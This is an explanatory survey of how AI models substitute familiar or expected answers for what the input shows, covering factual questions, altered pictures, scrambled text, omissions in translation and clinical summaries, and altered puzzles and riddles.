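The detector did best on ScientistQA when the model knew the deciding facts. This fits the theory, since removing a misleading cue can reveal the right answer only if the model has learned it. Disagreement between repeated answers was a poor signal there, probably because a strong association produces the same wrong answer each time. The detector did worse on mathematics, perhaps because errors in a long calculation seldom depend on one phrase.

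The score of 0.910 depends partly on the internal states, so it doesn't test the latent-key model in isolation, although a comparable detector without the removal step did worse. A detector trained only on questions about scientists still scored 0.931 on athletes, musicians and buildings, so it had not just memorized facts about scientists. The method needs access to the model's weights, an alternative answer for comparison and many extra runs per question. Choosing spans by attention or gradients reduced the number of runs with little loss of accuracy.

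### Wrong answers in ordinary factual questions

The questions in ScientistQA are deliberately difficult, so they do not show how often frequent associations mislead models on ordinary questions. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, were early to describe how such associations can mislead models, using the hypothetical example of a model that names Toronto as the capital of Canada. They compared co-occurrence counts with models' answers on a set of facts covering 41 relations.

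A later study, *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025), examined models' wrong answers. It asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. It counted how many Wikipedia articles mentioned both the subject of the question and the model's answer, and how many mentioned both the subject and the correct answer. For ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5 Turbo), about 20% to 40% of the wrong answers co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did, depending on the topic. About 40% to 70% were more popular than the right answer, measured by the number of Wikipedia language editions that covered them.

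The 20% to 40% range does not hold for the five open models in the study, whose shares were 5% to 10% for films, 9% to 16% for songs and 33% to 47% for birthplaces. For most of these models, the typical wrong answer about a film or song never appeared in the same Wikipedia article as the subject. Many of these answers were still popular names, so the models may have guessed someone well known rather than someone associated with the subject.

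The birthplace figures also need care, because players and cities seldom appear together in Wikipedia. For ChatGPT's errors, the median count was one article for both the right and the wrong city, so a single extra article could decide which city co-occurred more often with the player. Ni and colleagues do not report how often a random but plausible answer would pass the same test, so it is hard to tell how much of any share is due to chance. They also point out that Wikipedia is only a stand-in for the models' real training data and that their results are correlations. In terms of the four conditions for a shortcut, the study shows that an association probably exists, but not that it caused the error.

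The study offers little evidence that larger models are more prone to these errors. For Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers that co-occurred more often than the right one was 4.7%, 4.5% and 5.7% for films. It was nearly constant for songs and fell from 47% to 41% for birthplaces.

Co-occurrence was also related to the models' confidence. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers, those that appeared more often with the subject tended to have higher probabilities. The correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs after adjusting for popularity, but only 0.04 for birthplaces.

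But frequent co-occurrence still accompanied correct answers more often than wrong ones. ChatGPT's correct answers about films appeared with the subject in a median of nine articles, compared with two for its wrong answers. When Ni and colleagues combined this count with the model's confidence to predict which answers were correct, the average AUROC across all models and topics rose from 0.840 to 0.877.

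## Reporting the expected item instead of the one shown

In the ScientistQA questions, the model had to recall the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist, so some of its errors could have come from not knowing that fact. Pictures allow a stricter test because they can contain everything the model needs to answer. If a photograph shows a dog with five legs and the model answers that it has four, the model has substituted the expected number for the one shown, provided that it detected the fifth leg.

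### How a model combines a picture with its expectations

A vision-language model joins a language model to a vision encoder, a network that turns the parts of an image into vectors. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the format of the language model's token vectors, and the language model then processes them much like text.

Developers of vision-language models usually train the encoder and the language model separately, then align the two on images with captions, and finally fine-tune the combined model on instructions about images (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). The language model has therefore learned from text that dogs have four legs before it receives its first image.

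What the model would predict from the text alone is its language prior. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, measure how much the image adds to it:

image gain = log p(token | image, prompt) − log p(token | prompt)

Suppose that without the picture, a model gives "four" a probability of 0.95 and "five" a probability of 0.01. The picture must then favor "five" over "four" by a factor of more than 95 for "five" to become the more likely answer. As in the previous section, the evidence has to outweigh the prior, but here the evidence is visual.

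### Objects that are not in the picture

Researchers first studied the problem as object hallucination, in which a model mentions things that the image does not contain. Li and colleagues tested five models on photographs from MSCOCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. LLaVA named at least one absent object in 62.7% of its captions when asked for a brief description, and in 32.7% when asked for a short caption. Another model, InstructBLIP, stayed below 4% with both prompts, though its captions averaged only about eight words.

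In four of the models, 42% to 55% of the objects they wrongly reported were among the ten most frequent in the collection. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% were among the ten objects that most often appear with one. Chance is unlikely to explain this, especially since frequent objects are often in the picture, and reporting them is then correct. But some objects, such as people and chairs, are probably on both lists, so these figures do not separate the effect of co-occurrence from that of frequency.

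Because the caption results depended so much on the prompt, Li and colleagues designed a test called POPE (polling-based object probing evaluation). It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer is "yes" for half of them. For the other half, POPE chooses absent objects in one of three ways:

- Random negatives are any objects that the image lacks.
- Popular negatives are the most frequent objects in the whole dataset that the image lacks.
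- Adversarial negatives are the objects that most often accompany what is in the picture, but are missing from this one.

For a picture of a fork on a table, a random negative might be a giraffe, and an adversarial negative might be a knife. If a model wrongly reports the knife but not the giraffe, co-occurrence is a likely cause.

This comparison works only if the model can answer POPE's random questions, and several early models could not. LLaVA scored 54.4% on them and answered "yes" 95% of the time. MultiModal-GPT scored 50.0%, which a model would get by always answering "yes". Errors like these reflect a bias toward answering "yes" and have little to do with which objects often appear together.

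### Counting in altered pictures

Asking models to count avoids their tendency to agree with the question. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of well-known things and asked models to count the part they had changed. They tested five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five identified the original subjects and counted correctly every time. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual number or the well-known answer.

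| Task | Example of a change | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| Animals | A puma with five legs | 2.12 |
| Logos | An Adidas logo with four stripes | 6.13 |
| Flags | One star or stripe too many | 9.25 |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing from the starting position | 26.25 |
| Game boards | One row or column too many | 2.26 |
| Optical illusions | Two circles that really do differ in size | 50.87 |
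| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44 |

The overall average includes the optical illusions, which are yes-or-no questions with a chance level of 50%. Without them, the average falls to 11.4%. For the illusions, the models were right on 78% of the original versions but only 24% of the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the exception and did better on the altered versions.

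The grids differ from the other tasks because Vo and colleagues invented the patterns, so no model could have memorized them. Even so, 56% of the wrong answers matched the number suggested by the surrounding cells. A model's expectation can therefore come from the rest of the picture as well as from training.

The team also asked direct questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models scored 100% on the original pictures and 25.11% on the altered ones. The right answer was always "yes" for the originals and "no" for the altered pictures, so a model that always agreed would score 100% and 0%. A habit of agreeing may therefore account for part of the gap.

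The perfect scores on the original pictures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that recognizes a Go board can answer 19 from memory. When the board has 18 or 20 lines, the model must count them, which is hard even without a misleading expectation. Some of the altered details were also small, such as the emblem on a car. People who saw the pictures for a limited time scored between about 45% and 96%.

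Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) reduced these difficulties in *CounterCount* by keeping most counts small and checking by hand that every altered part was fully visible. Their 554 pairs of pictures include a parrot with four legs and a T-shirt with four sleeves. They used multiple-choice questions to test 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people averaged 98.9% and 97.5%.

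The newer models thus do much better than the 2025 results might suggest, though the pictures are also easier. Of their errors on altered pictures, 77% gave the usual count. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have given the usual count a third of the time. Accuracy was similar, at 46.8%, when the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from the options.

Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. When the picture lacked a part, as with a three-legged dog, they gave the usual count in 64% to 67% of cases, compared with 22% to 36% when parts were added. A missing leg leaves nothing in the image to attend to, so giving the usual count there resembles filling in a gap.

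A good score on normal pictures did not predict a good score on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures (96.9%) but only 47.5% on altered ones, behind Google's much smaller Gemma 4 31B at 64.6%. But Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off, so these figures may understate what such models achieve in ordinary use.

The effect of model size is unclear here too. In *CounterCount*, larger models were more accurate on altered pictures in most of the open model families, but Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of two older families gave the usual answer more often.

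### What sets off the usual count

Recognizing the subject in the picture is apparently enough to make a model give the usual count, even when the question doesn't name the subject. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced specific names in the questions with general terms, such as "parrot" with "animal" in "How many legs does this parrot have?", and accuracy hardly changed. Text can still add to the effect. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture, accuracy fell by 4.5 points.

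If models give the usual answer because they recognize the subject, making it harder to recognize should improve accuracy. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the background of their pictures, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. For animals, this may have made the legs easier to see as well as making the animal harder to identify. *CounterCount* separated these effects better by keeping the counted parts sharp and the same size while blurring everything else. Accuracy rose by only 4.3 points. The blur could not hide the subject completely, since a leg or a feather can be enough to identify a bird.

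Telling the models that some pictures had been altered and that they should count only what they saw also raised accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Letting four open models reason before answering added 3.8 points. On a subset of the questions in the earlier tests by Vo and colleagues, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer and then declined. None of these measures brought the models close to human accuracy.

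### Reading scrambled text

Researchers can control the strength of the expectation more finely in text recognition, because they can scramble a page a little or a lot. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, did this with DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses a page image into a small number of vectors and then writes out the text. When the page contained "has ayreadl", the model wrote "has already". When the page contained "eepetadr", a scrambled form of "repeated", the model wrote "expected".

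The table gives average precision on 112 English pages. The three settings, Tiny, Small and Base, use increasing numbers of vectors per page.

| Text on the page | Tiny (%) | Small (%) | Base (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 88.0 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| Two letters swapped in 5% of words | 83.7 | 91.5 | 95.5 |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1 | 88.1 | 93.8 |
| All letters shuffled in 5% of words | 81.8 | 91.2 | 95.8 |
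| All letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7 | 86.6 | 94.0 |
| Random letters throughout | 19.8 | 42.1 | 61.7 |

The less visual information the model had, the more it depended on familiar words. In the Tiny setting, shuffling a tenth of the words lowered performance by 11.3 points, so the errors probably spread to intact words.

The random letters were legible. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system that recognizes characters in a separate step, read them with 89.5% precision, only 4.9 points below its score on normal text. Other vision-language models lost 40 to 60 points. But no likely word could replace random letters, so the last row shows a general dependence on familiar text. Reading "ayreadl" as "already" is better evidence of substitution.

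Karamolegkou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Ancient Greek, which appears far less often than English in models' training data. They either shuffled the words within each sentence or redistributed the letters among the words, and measured the character error rate, roughly the share of characters a system gets wrong. The error rates in the table exclude accents and spaces. Kraken and Tesseract are traditional systems, and the rest are vision-language models.

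| System | Unaltered (%) | Words shuffled (%) | Letters scrambled (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kraken | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Tesseract | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5 | 6 | 26 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 6 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 2 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 13–14 | 18 | 82 |

Changing the order of the words had little effect, so the models seem to rely more on spelling than on word order. The two kinds of system also differ less sharply than they appear to in the last column. Scrambling the letters roughly quadrupled LightOnOCR's error rate, but it did the same to the error rates of Kraken and Tesseract, which were lower to begin with.

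The same expectations may help on real documents. In the Uruguayan archive described earlier, *When Low CER is Not Enough* found a median character error rate of 1.7% for Qwen 3.6 with reasoning, compared with 5.7% for the best traditional system. Many of these pages are badly degraded, and context can help a model recover a blurred word. But Qwen 3.6 also corrected some misspellings, despite instructions to preserve the original spelling.

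### Whether the model saw the detail

All of these errors could also be explained by the vision encoder losing the detail. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that if the models were simply bad at counting, their errors would be spread over many numbers. That is true of a model that registers all five legs and miscounts them. But if the encoder lost the fifth leg, the model will give the usual count of four because that is the best available guess. The high scores of people and of PaddleOCR do not rule this out either, because they show only that the image contains the detail.

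Vo and colleagues tested the encoder directly in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal vectors as input, to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. The probe was right 95.3% of the time using the encoder's output and 89.1% of the time using the last layer of the language model. The full model did not use this information, although it was still present in the last layer. It scored 49.7%, no better than chance, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals.

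This is the most direct evidence against the rival explanation, but it has two weaknesses. An image generator had added the fifth legs, so the probe may have picked up traces of the editing as well as the legs. The model also scored only 65.5% at telling four plain rectangles from five, where there is no usual number to bias the answer, although a probe on its encoder reached 99.4%. Much of its error therefore came from converting what it had encoded into a number, whatever the subject. Its language model has only 0.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

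Alzahrani and colleagues measured attention in two open models and found that the parts to be counted received 20% and 35% more of it when the answer was right than when it was wrong. To test whether extra attention improves accuracy, they added log α to the attention scores of those parts in selected heads, with α set to 2 or 3. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, this doubles or triples the parts' weight relative to other positions. The change adds no information about the image, so any improvement must come from evidence the encoder had already passed on. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by 3.3 points across 14 models. This estimate is generous because the team chose the best of 12 settings for each model, and it still leaves most of the 42-point drop unexplained.

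For text recognition, image gain can distinguish a guess from a misreading. If a model writes a wrong word because the word is likely, removing the image should barely change its probability. Karamolegkou and colleagues found this pattern in olmOCR, a model specialized for reading documents. When it replaced a Greek word with a different one, the median gain was 0.17, so the image made the wrong token only about 1.2 times as probable. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, the median was 1.97, so the image made the wrong token about seven times as probable. Its wrong words were just as fluent, but they depended on something in the image.

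The difference between the two models did not appear in Arabic, where whole-word errors had a lower median gain than small misreadings in all three models tested. A plausible wrong word is therefore not enough to show that a model ignored the image, and whether it did can vary with the model and the script.

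## Leaving rare or difficult inputs out

A model can also skip a word that is hard to predict. The result may read better than a complete text because the awkward part is gone. Researchers understand this error best in machine translation, where the source text shows everything the output should contain. They call the omission of source words under-translation.

### How an incomplete translation can score higher

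Many translation systems use beam search, which builds several candidate translations in parallel. At each step, the system extends the candidates by one token and keeps only the few with the best scores. A candidate is finished when the model adds an end marker. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Addressing the Under-Translation Problem from the Perspective of Decoding Objective*, trace under-translation to the score that ranks the candidates:

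score = log P(Y | X) / |Y|^α

X is the source text, Y is the candidate translation and |Y| is its length. The setting α, called the length penalty, is often 1. Log-probabilities are negative, so every added word lowers the total, and dividing by length is meant to stop candidates from winning just because they are short. But when α is 1, the score is the average log-probability per word, so leaving out the least probable words can raise it.

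Suppose a complete translation has eight easy words with a log-probability of −0.2 each (a probability of 0.82) and two hard ones at −2.0 each (0.14). For simplicity, ignore the cost of ending it. Its score is

(8 × −0.2 + 2 × −2.0) / 10 = −5.6 / 10 = −0.56.

A second candidate leaves out the two hard words. The model gives the end marker a probability of only 0.22 at that point, because the sentence is unfinished, which adds −1.5. The score is

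(8 × −0.2 − 1.5) / 8 = −3.1 / 8 ≈ −0.39.

The incomplete translation scores higher. The complete one would score higher only if the model gave the early end marker a probability below about 6% (a negative log probability above 2.88).

Shao and colleagues derive a general condition for the case where a candidate drops the last sentence of a document. The complete translation wins if

−log P(end) / (number of dropped words) > α × (average for the kept text) − (average for the dropped text),

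where both averages are log-probabilities per word. In the example, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 1.61. Because the left side divides by the number of dropped words, the cost of ending early has to grow in proportion to that number. In their experiments the cost did grow, but too slowly, so dropping a whole difficult sentence could pay off.

### The three-word experiment

Shao and colleagues invented a language of three words, A, B and C, to count such errors automatically. The most likely translation of each word was the word itself, with a probability of 80% for A, 60% for B and 40% for C. The other two words were equally likely. The best translation of any sentence was therefore an exact copy, and an output shorter than its source was missing at least one word.

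A small transformer trained on a million sentence pairs of up to 20 words under-translated 53 of 1,000 new sentences and produced outputs that were too long for 12. As deliberate noise, 15% of the words in the training data were either missing from the translation or translated twice. Both kinds of noise were equally common, so the noise alone does not explain why omissions were over four times as frequent as repetitions.

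C, the word with the least predictable translation, made up 37.2% of the words in the under-translated sentences and 32.9% overall, a modest difference based on 53 sentences. The pattern was clearer in short documents made by joining sentences together. The model left out a sentence, usually the last one, in 27 of 1,000 documents, and C made up 43.7% of the words in the omitted sentences.

### A stronger penalty for ending early

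Since the model already gives the end marker a lower probability when a translation is incomplete, Shao and colleagues proposed giving that signal more weight. Their method first compares the end marker with the next most likely token. If the end marker is less than about 2.7 times as probable (a gap of 1 in log-probability), the candidate is suspect and its score becomes

[log P(Y | X) + λ log P(end)] / |Y|^α, with λ = 0.4 × min(|Y|, 20).

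In the worked example, λ is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so a suspect early ending incurs an additional penalty of 4.8. This lowers the incomplete translation's score from −0.39 to about −0.99, so the complete one scores higher.

The team also tested the penalty on a Llama 2 7B model they had fine-tuned for Chinese–English translation. People checked the outputs for 300 sentences and 100 documents. The table shows the percentage of outputs with each type of error.

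| Test | Omissions before | Omissions after | Repetitions or additions before | Repetitions or additions after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Three-word sentences | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Three-word documents | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chinese–English sentences | 9.7 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Chinese–English documents | 14.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

On real text, the penalty corrected nine of 29 incomplete sentences and reduced the number of incomplete documents from 14 to 10. It changed only 24 of the 300 sentences. An older method, which rewards attention to every source word, also corrected nine but changed 77. Raising α to 2.5 corrected five and changed 48. That value would still be too low in the worked example, where the complete translation scores highest only when α exceeds about 2.65.

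The penalty mainly reduces omissions at the end of a text. It re-ranks finished candidates, so it cannot help if beam search discarded the complete translation at an earlier step. The explanation based on length-normalized scores applies less directly to chatbots, which usually sample one token at a time and never compare finished candidates. Chatbots can still stop too early or skip a difficult item, but for other reasons.

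### Rare words and uncertain words

The three-word experiment shows that uncertainty can cause omissions, but it provides little evidence about the effect of rarity. A, B and C were equally common in the source sentences, each appearing about 3.5 million times in the training set. C was dropped more often because it had several plausible translations, so each had a low probability. A rare word can be much easier to translate. An unfamiliar surname, for instance, usually has only one translation, the surname itself.

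This may be why early neural systems handled rare words better than many researchers expected. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared a neural system with an older statistical one of similar overall quality on German–English news. The neural system correctly translated 60.1% of words absent from its training data and 52.2% of words seen once, compared with 53.2% and 48.6% for the statistical system. Many of these words were names, which the neural system could copy token by token. It did worse on rare verbs and adjectives, and in one case it substituted "stabbed" for "einkesselte" (closed in on).

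The neural system did leave out more words, dropping 3,769 of 64,379 source words (5.9%) compared with 2,274 (3.5%) for the statistical system. Both systems dropped very rare and very frequent words more often than those in between. A word counted as dropped if an alignment program could not match it to any word in the output, so some of these omissions were probably not errors. For example, a good English translation often leaves out common German particles such as "doch".

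*Salute the Classic* (2024) repeated the analysis with two Llama 2 models and a conventional translation model. The table shows the percentage of words dropped at selected frequencies.

| Word frequency | Distinct words | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Conventional model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 80 | 6.6 | 12.0 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 22 | 3.9 | 15.4 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| 3–4 | 28 | 13.5 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
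| 5–8 | 22 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| 9–16 | 46 | 6.3 | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| 2,000–3,999 | 380 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| 64,000 or more | 2,658 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 12.1 |

The paper concludes that language models omit infrequent words, and highlights the 13.5% omission rate in the fourth row. That figure rests on only 28 distinct words, and the same model dropped few of the words with a frequency of 0, 1 or 2. Combining the six rarest groups, weighted by their number of distinct words, gives a steadier estimate. The 13B model dropped about 12% of these rare words and the 7B model about 7%, while both dropped under 5% of the most frequent words. The conventional model dropped about 8% of the rare words and 12% of the most frequent ones.

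This is the most direct evidence that language models leave out rare words more often than common ones, though it comes from only two 2023 models and one language pair. The larger model did worse, but the result doesn't show that size was the cause, because the team fine-tuned the larger model on 10,000 sentence pairs and the smaller one on 100,000.

Later studies offer only indirect evidence about rarity. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) found that corpus frequency helped flag passages likely to contain critical errors in three commercial models' translations of the ancient physician Galen. The errors were of every kind, including mistranslated drug names, so the result isn't specific to omissions. *Beyond Omission* (2026) compared three models in English and Bengali, a language with far less training text. The models did not omit critical information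 more often in Bengali, although two of them scored lower in Bengali on broader measures of whether an answer covered what the task required.

Input length has a clearer effect on omissions. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) found that omissions and additions rose sharply with input length in many open models. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) also reports substantial omissions when the input exceeds about 4,000 tokens.

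Omission rates depend heavily on the text and the model. When eight models translated passages from the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) classed fewer than 5.4% of each model's outputs as omissions and at least a quarter as mistranslations. In translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) found that omission or truncation was the most common major error, with 52 cases, but 48 of those came from one model, Grok 4.3.

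### Dropping part of a question

A model can also drop one of the conditions in a question. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o was asked for three Spanish explorers who had sailed around the world. GPT-4o included Ferdinand Magellan, noting that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. Magellan also died before the voyage ended. Juan Sebastián Elcano, the less famous Spaniard who completed it, meets both conditions.

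Hao and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 on questions with several conditions. The share of answers that met every condition ranged from 20% for Mistral 7B to 57% for Llama 3 70B. Adding conditions lowered the share for most models and topics. Reading through the failures, the team noticed that models tended to name famous people or things that did not fit the conditions. The responses often included a statement that the answer did not fit, so the failures were not simply due to a missed condition.

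The preference for famous subjects resembles overshadowing, since the model gives a well-known name and overlooks the condition that should exclude it. Hao and colleagues' observation suggests a link with frequency in training data, but they did not measure how famous the wrong answers were or how often those answers appeared in the data.

### Omissions in clinical notes and summaries

Hospitals increasingly use language models to summarize patient records and draft notes from recorded consultations. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five unsupported statements. In another evaluation, 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries contained omissions and 42% contained unsupported statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits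 of notes drafted from consultations, in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

These studies show that omissions are common, but they did not examine whether the missing facts were rare. Clinicians also leave facts out. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the collection for which they give a breakdown, missing facts accounted for 56% of the discrepancies.

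Counting omissions also requires deciding what matters, because a summary is supposed to leave out most of the record. To do this, Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to identify which sentences in the record were reflected in clinicians' summaries. For a new admission, the model selects the 100 sentences a clinician would be most likely to include, and a language model checks whether the AI-generated summary covers them.

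Two clinicians then reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model had judged importance. Both clinicians agreed on an average of only 2.8 omissions with the first method and 0.7 with the language model, so they often disagreed about what the summary needed. Nobody checked the full records, so the number of omissions the method missed is unknown.

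How often a sentence recurred in the record barely predicted whether clinicians would include it in a summary, with an AUROC of 0.506 (0.5 is chance). A summarizer that relied on repetition would therefore choose poorly. But a detector trained on past summaries learns what clinicians usually include, so it may give a low rank to an unusual fact that matters for one patient. Lin and colleagues did not test this.

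### Why missing material is hard to notice

Models are much better at checking what is there than at noticing what is missing, so having a second model review the output may not catch omissions. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) measured this in *AbsenceBench* by giving models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, then asking for the missing items. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. A simple program could solve the task perfectly by comparing the two versions.

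The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. F1 combines the share of missing items found with the share of reported items that really were missing. For comparison, the team inserted unrelated lines into poems instead of removing lines. Three models found the insertions almost perfectly, with F1 scores of about 99.5%, but scored much lower on removed lines:

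| Model | Removed lines in poems | All removals | All removals, with gaps marked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 40.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 | 35.5 | 52.1 |

Fu and colleagues suggest that attention is the cause, because a deleted line leaves no key for a query to match. Marking each gap with a placeholder provides something to match, and the last column shows that this helped a lot. This is not conclusive evidence for their explanation, because a placeholder also shows where the gap is, which would make the task easier for any reader. The models date from early 2025, so the scores may no longer be representative of current models.

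Checking a clinical note is harder, because a note paraphrases the consultation and has no complete version to compare it with. Fox and colleagues built 495 test pairs, each with an accurate note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact from 293 of the copies and added or altered one in the other 202. They then tested eight ways of asking a model to judge the notes. Random scoring would rank the accurate note higher 50% of the time, counting ties as half. The judges did so 79% to 94% of the time for additions and alterations, but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions.

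In practice, a judge sees only one note at a time. Two of the eight designs flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also flagged 32% of the accurate ones. Asking eight times or rewording the instructions did not produce a usable detector. The best design did better on critical facts (68%) than on peripheral ones (57%), but these categories reflect medical importance, and Fox and colleagues did not grade facts by rarity.

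A similar gap appears when models review answer keys. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys and asked models to correct them. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing answers. The 72-billion-parameter model restored 38%, but it also added an average of 5.5 unsupported entries to keys that were already complete, so much of its apparent improvement came from writing more.

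GPT-5.1 caught many more errors in a version where it saw all 15 candidate words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". It found 94% of the wrong entries and 64% of the missing ones. But it also removed entries from 64% of the correct keys and added entries to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves a gain of 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Fuzzy word meanings cannot explain the gap between wrong and missing entries, because the rule determined exactly which words belonged.

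Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than wrong entries, because the reviewer first has to think of what is missing. In the most successful remedy in the study by Fox and colleagues, the model therefore lists the facts established in the consultation and checks the note for each one. A version that used separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the accurate ones. A version that did everything in a single request wrongly flagged 6.2% and still caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission. Both versions did poorly when the removed fact also appeared under another heading in the note.

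## Atypical cases and the tests that reveal shortcuts

Like the average training loss, an average test score can hide errors on rare or atypical items. Suppose a recording contains 1,000 words, 20 of them names, and a system transcribes it with 10 errors, all in the names. Its word error rate is 1%, but it got half the names wrong. A second system that gets every name right and makes 15 mistakes in common words has an error rate of 1.5%. A court that compares only these averages would choose the first system, even if it mainly needs to know who the witnesses mentioned.

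Scoring names separately solves this problem because names are easy to find. Atypical cases are harder to identify, and an ordinary test set contains them in about the same proportion as the training data. If the usual answer is right in 95% of cases, a model that always gives it scores 95%, while a model that has learned the intended rule but makes random errors in 6% of cases scores 94%.

Researchers need an out-of-distribution test to tell these two models apart, because in such a test the usual association no longer leads to the right answer. The questions about absent objects and altered pictures described earlier are tests of this kind for images. For text, researchers have altered familiar problems, planted shortcuts in training data, and written pairs of questions that differ in one fact.

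### Altered puzzles and riddles

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Recall*, wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, changing each so that the well-known answer is no longer correct. In one classic puzzle, an ant on each corner of a triangle picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. The chance that at least two ants collide is 3/4. In a variant, all the ants walk clockwise, so the chance is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still answered 3/4.

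The leading models solved the original puzzles almost perfectly. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 did best with 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (58.4%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (54.4%), while GPT-4o scored 29.5%. Five smaller open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%. The tested versions came out between October 2024 and May 2025.

The wording may have caused some of the errors. In the ant variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and one model wrote that it took this to mean a random direction. A low score on the variants also doesn't identify the cause of the failures, because a model could have memorized the answers to the originals and lack the ability to solve the variants.

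Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, looked more closely at the errors and also tested people. They collected 30 riddles and wrote a second version of each with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the explanation is simply that Monday comes after Sunday. Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each, and 100 people answered six items each.

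The models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered ones. These opposite weaknesses would not be visible in the overall averages, which were 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for people. The table shows some of the individual results.

| | Original riddles (%) | Altered riddles (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
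| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that was not there. To test whether memorization contributed, each model was given the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked to continue. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A general lack of ability would not produce that pattern. But memorization does not make the error inevitable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still did well on the altered ones.

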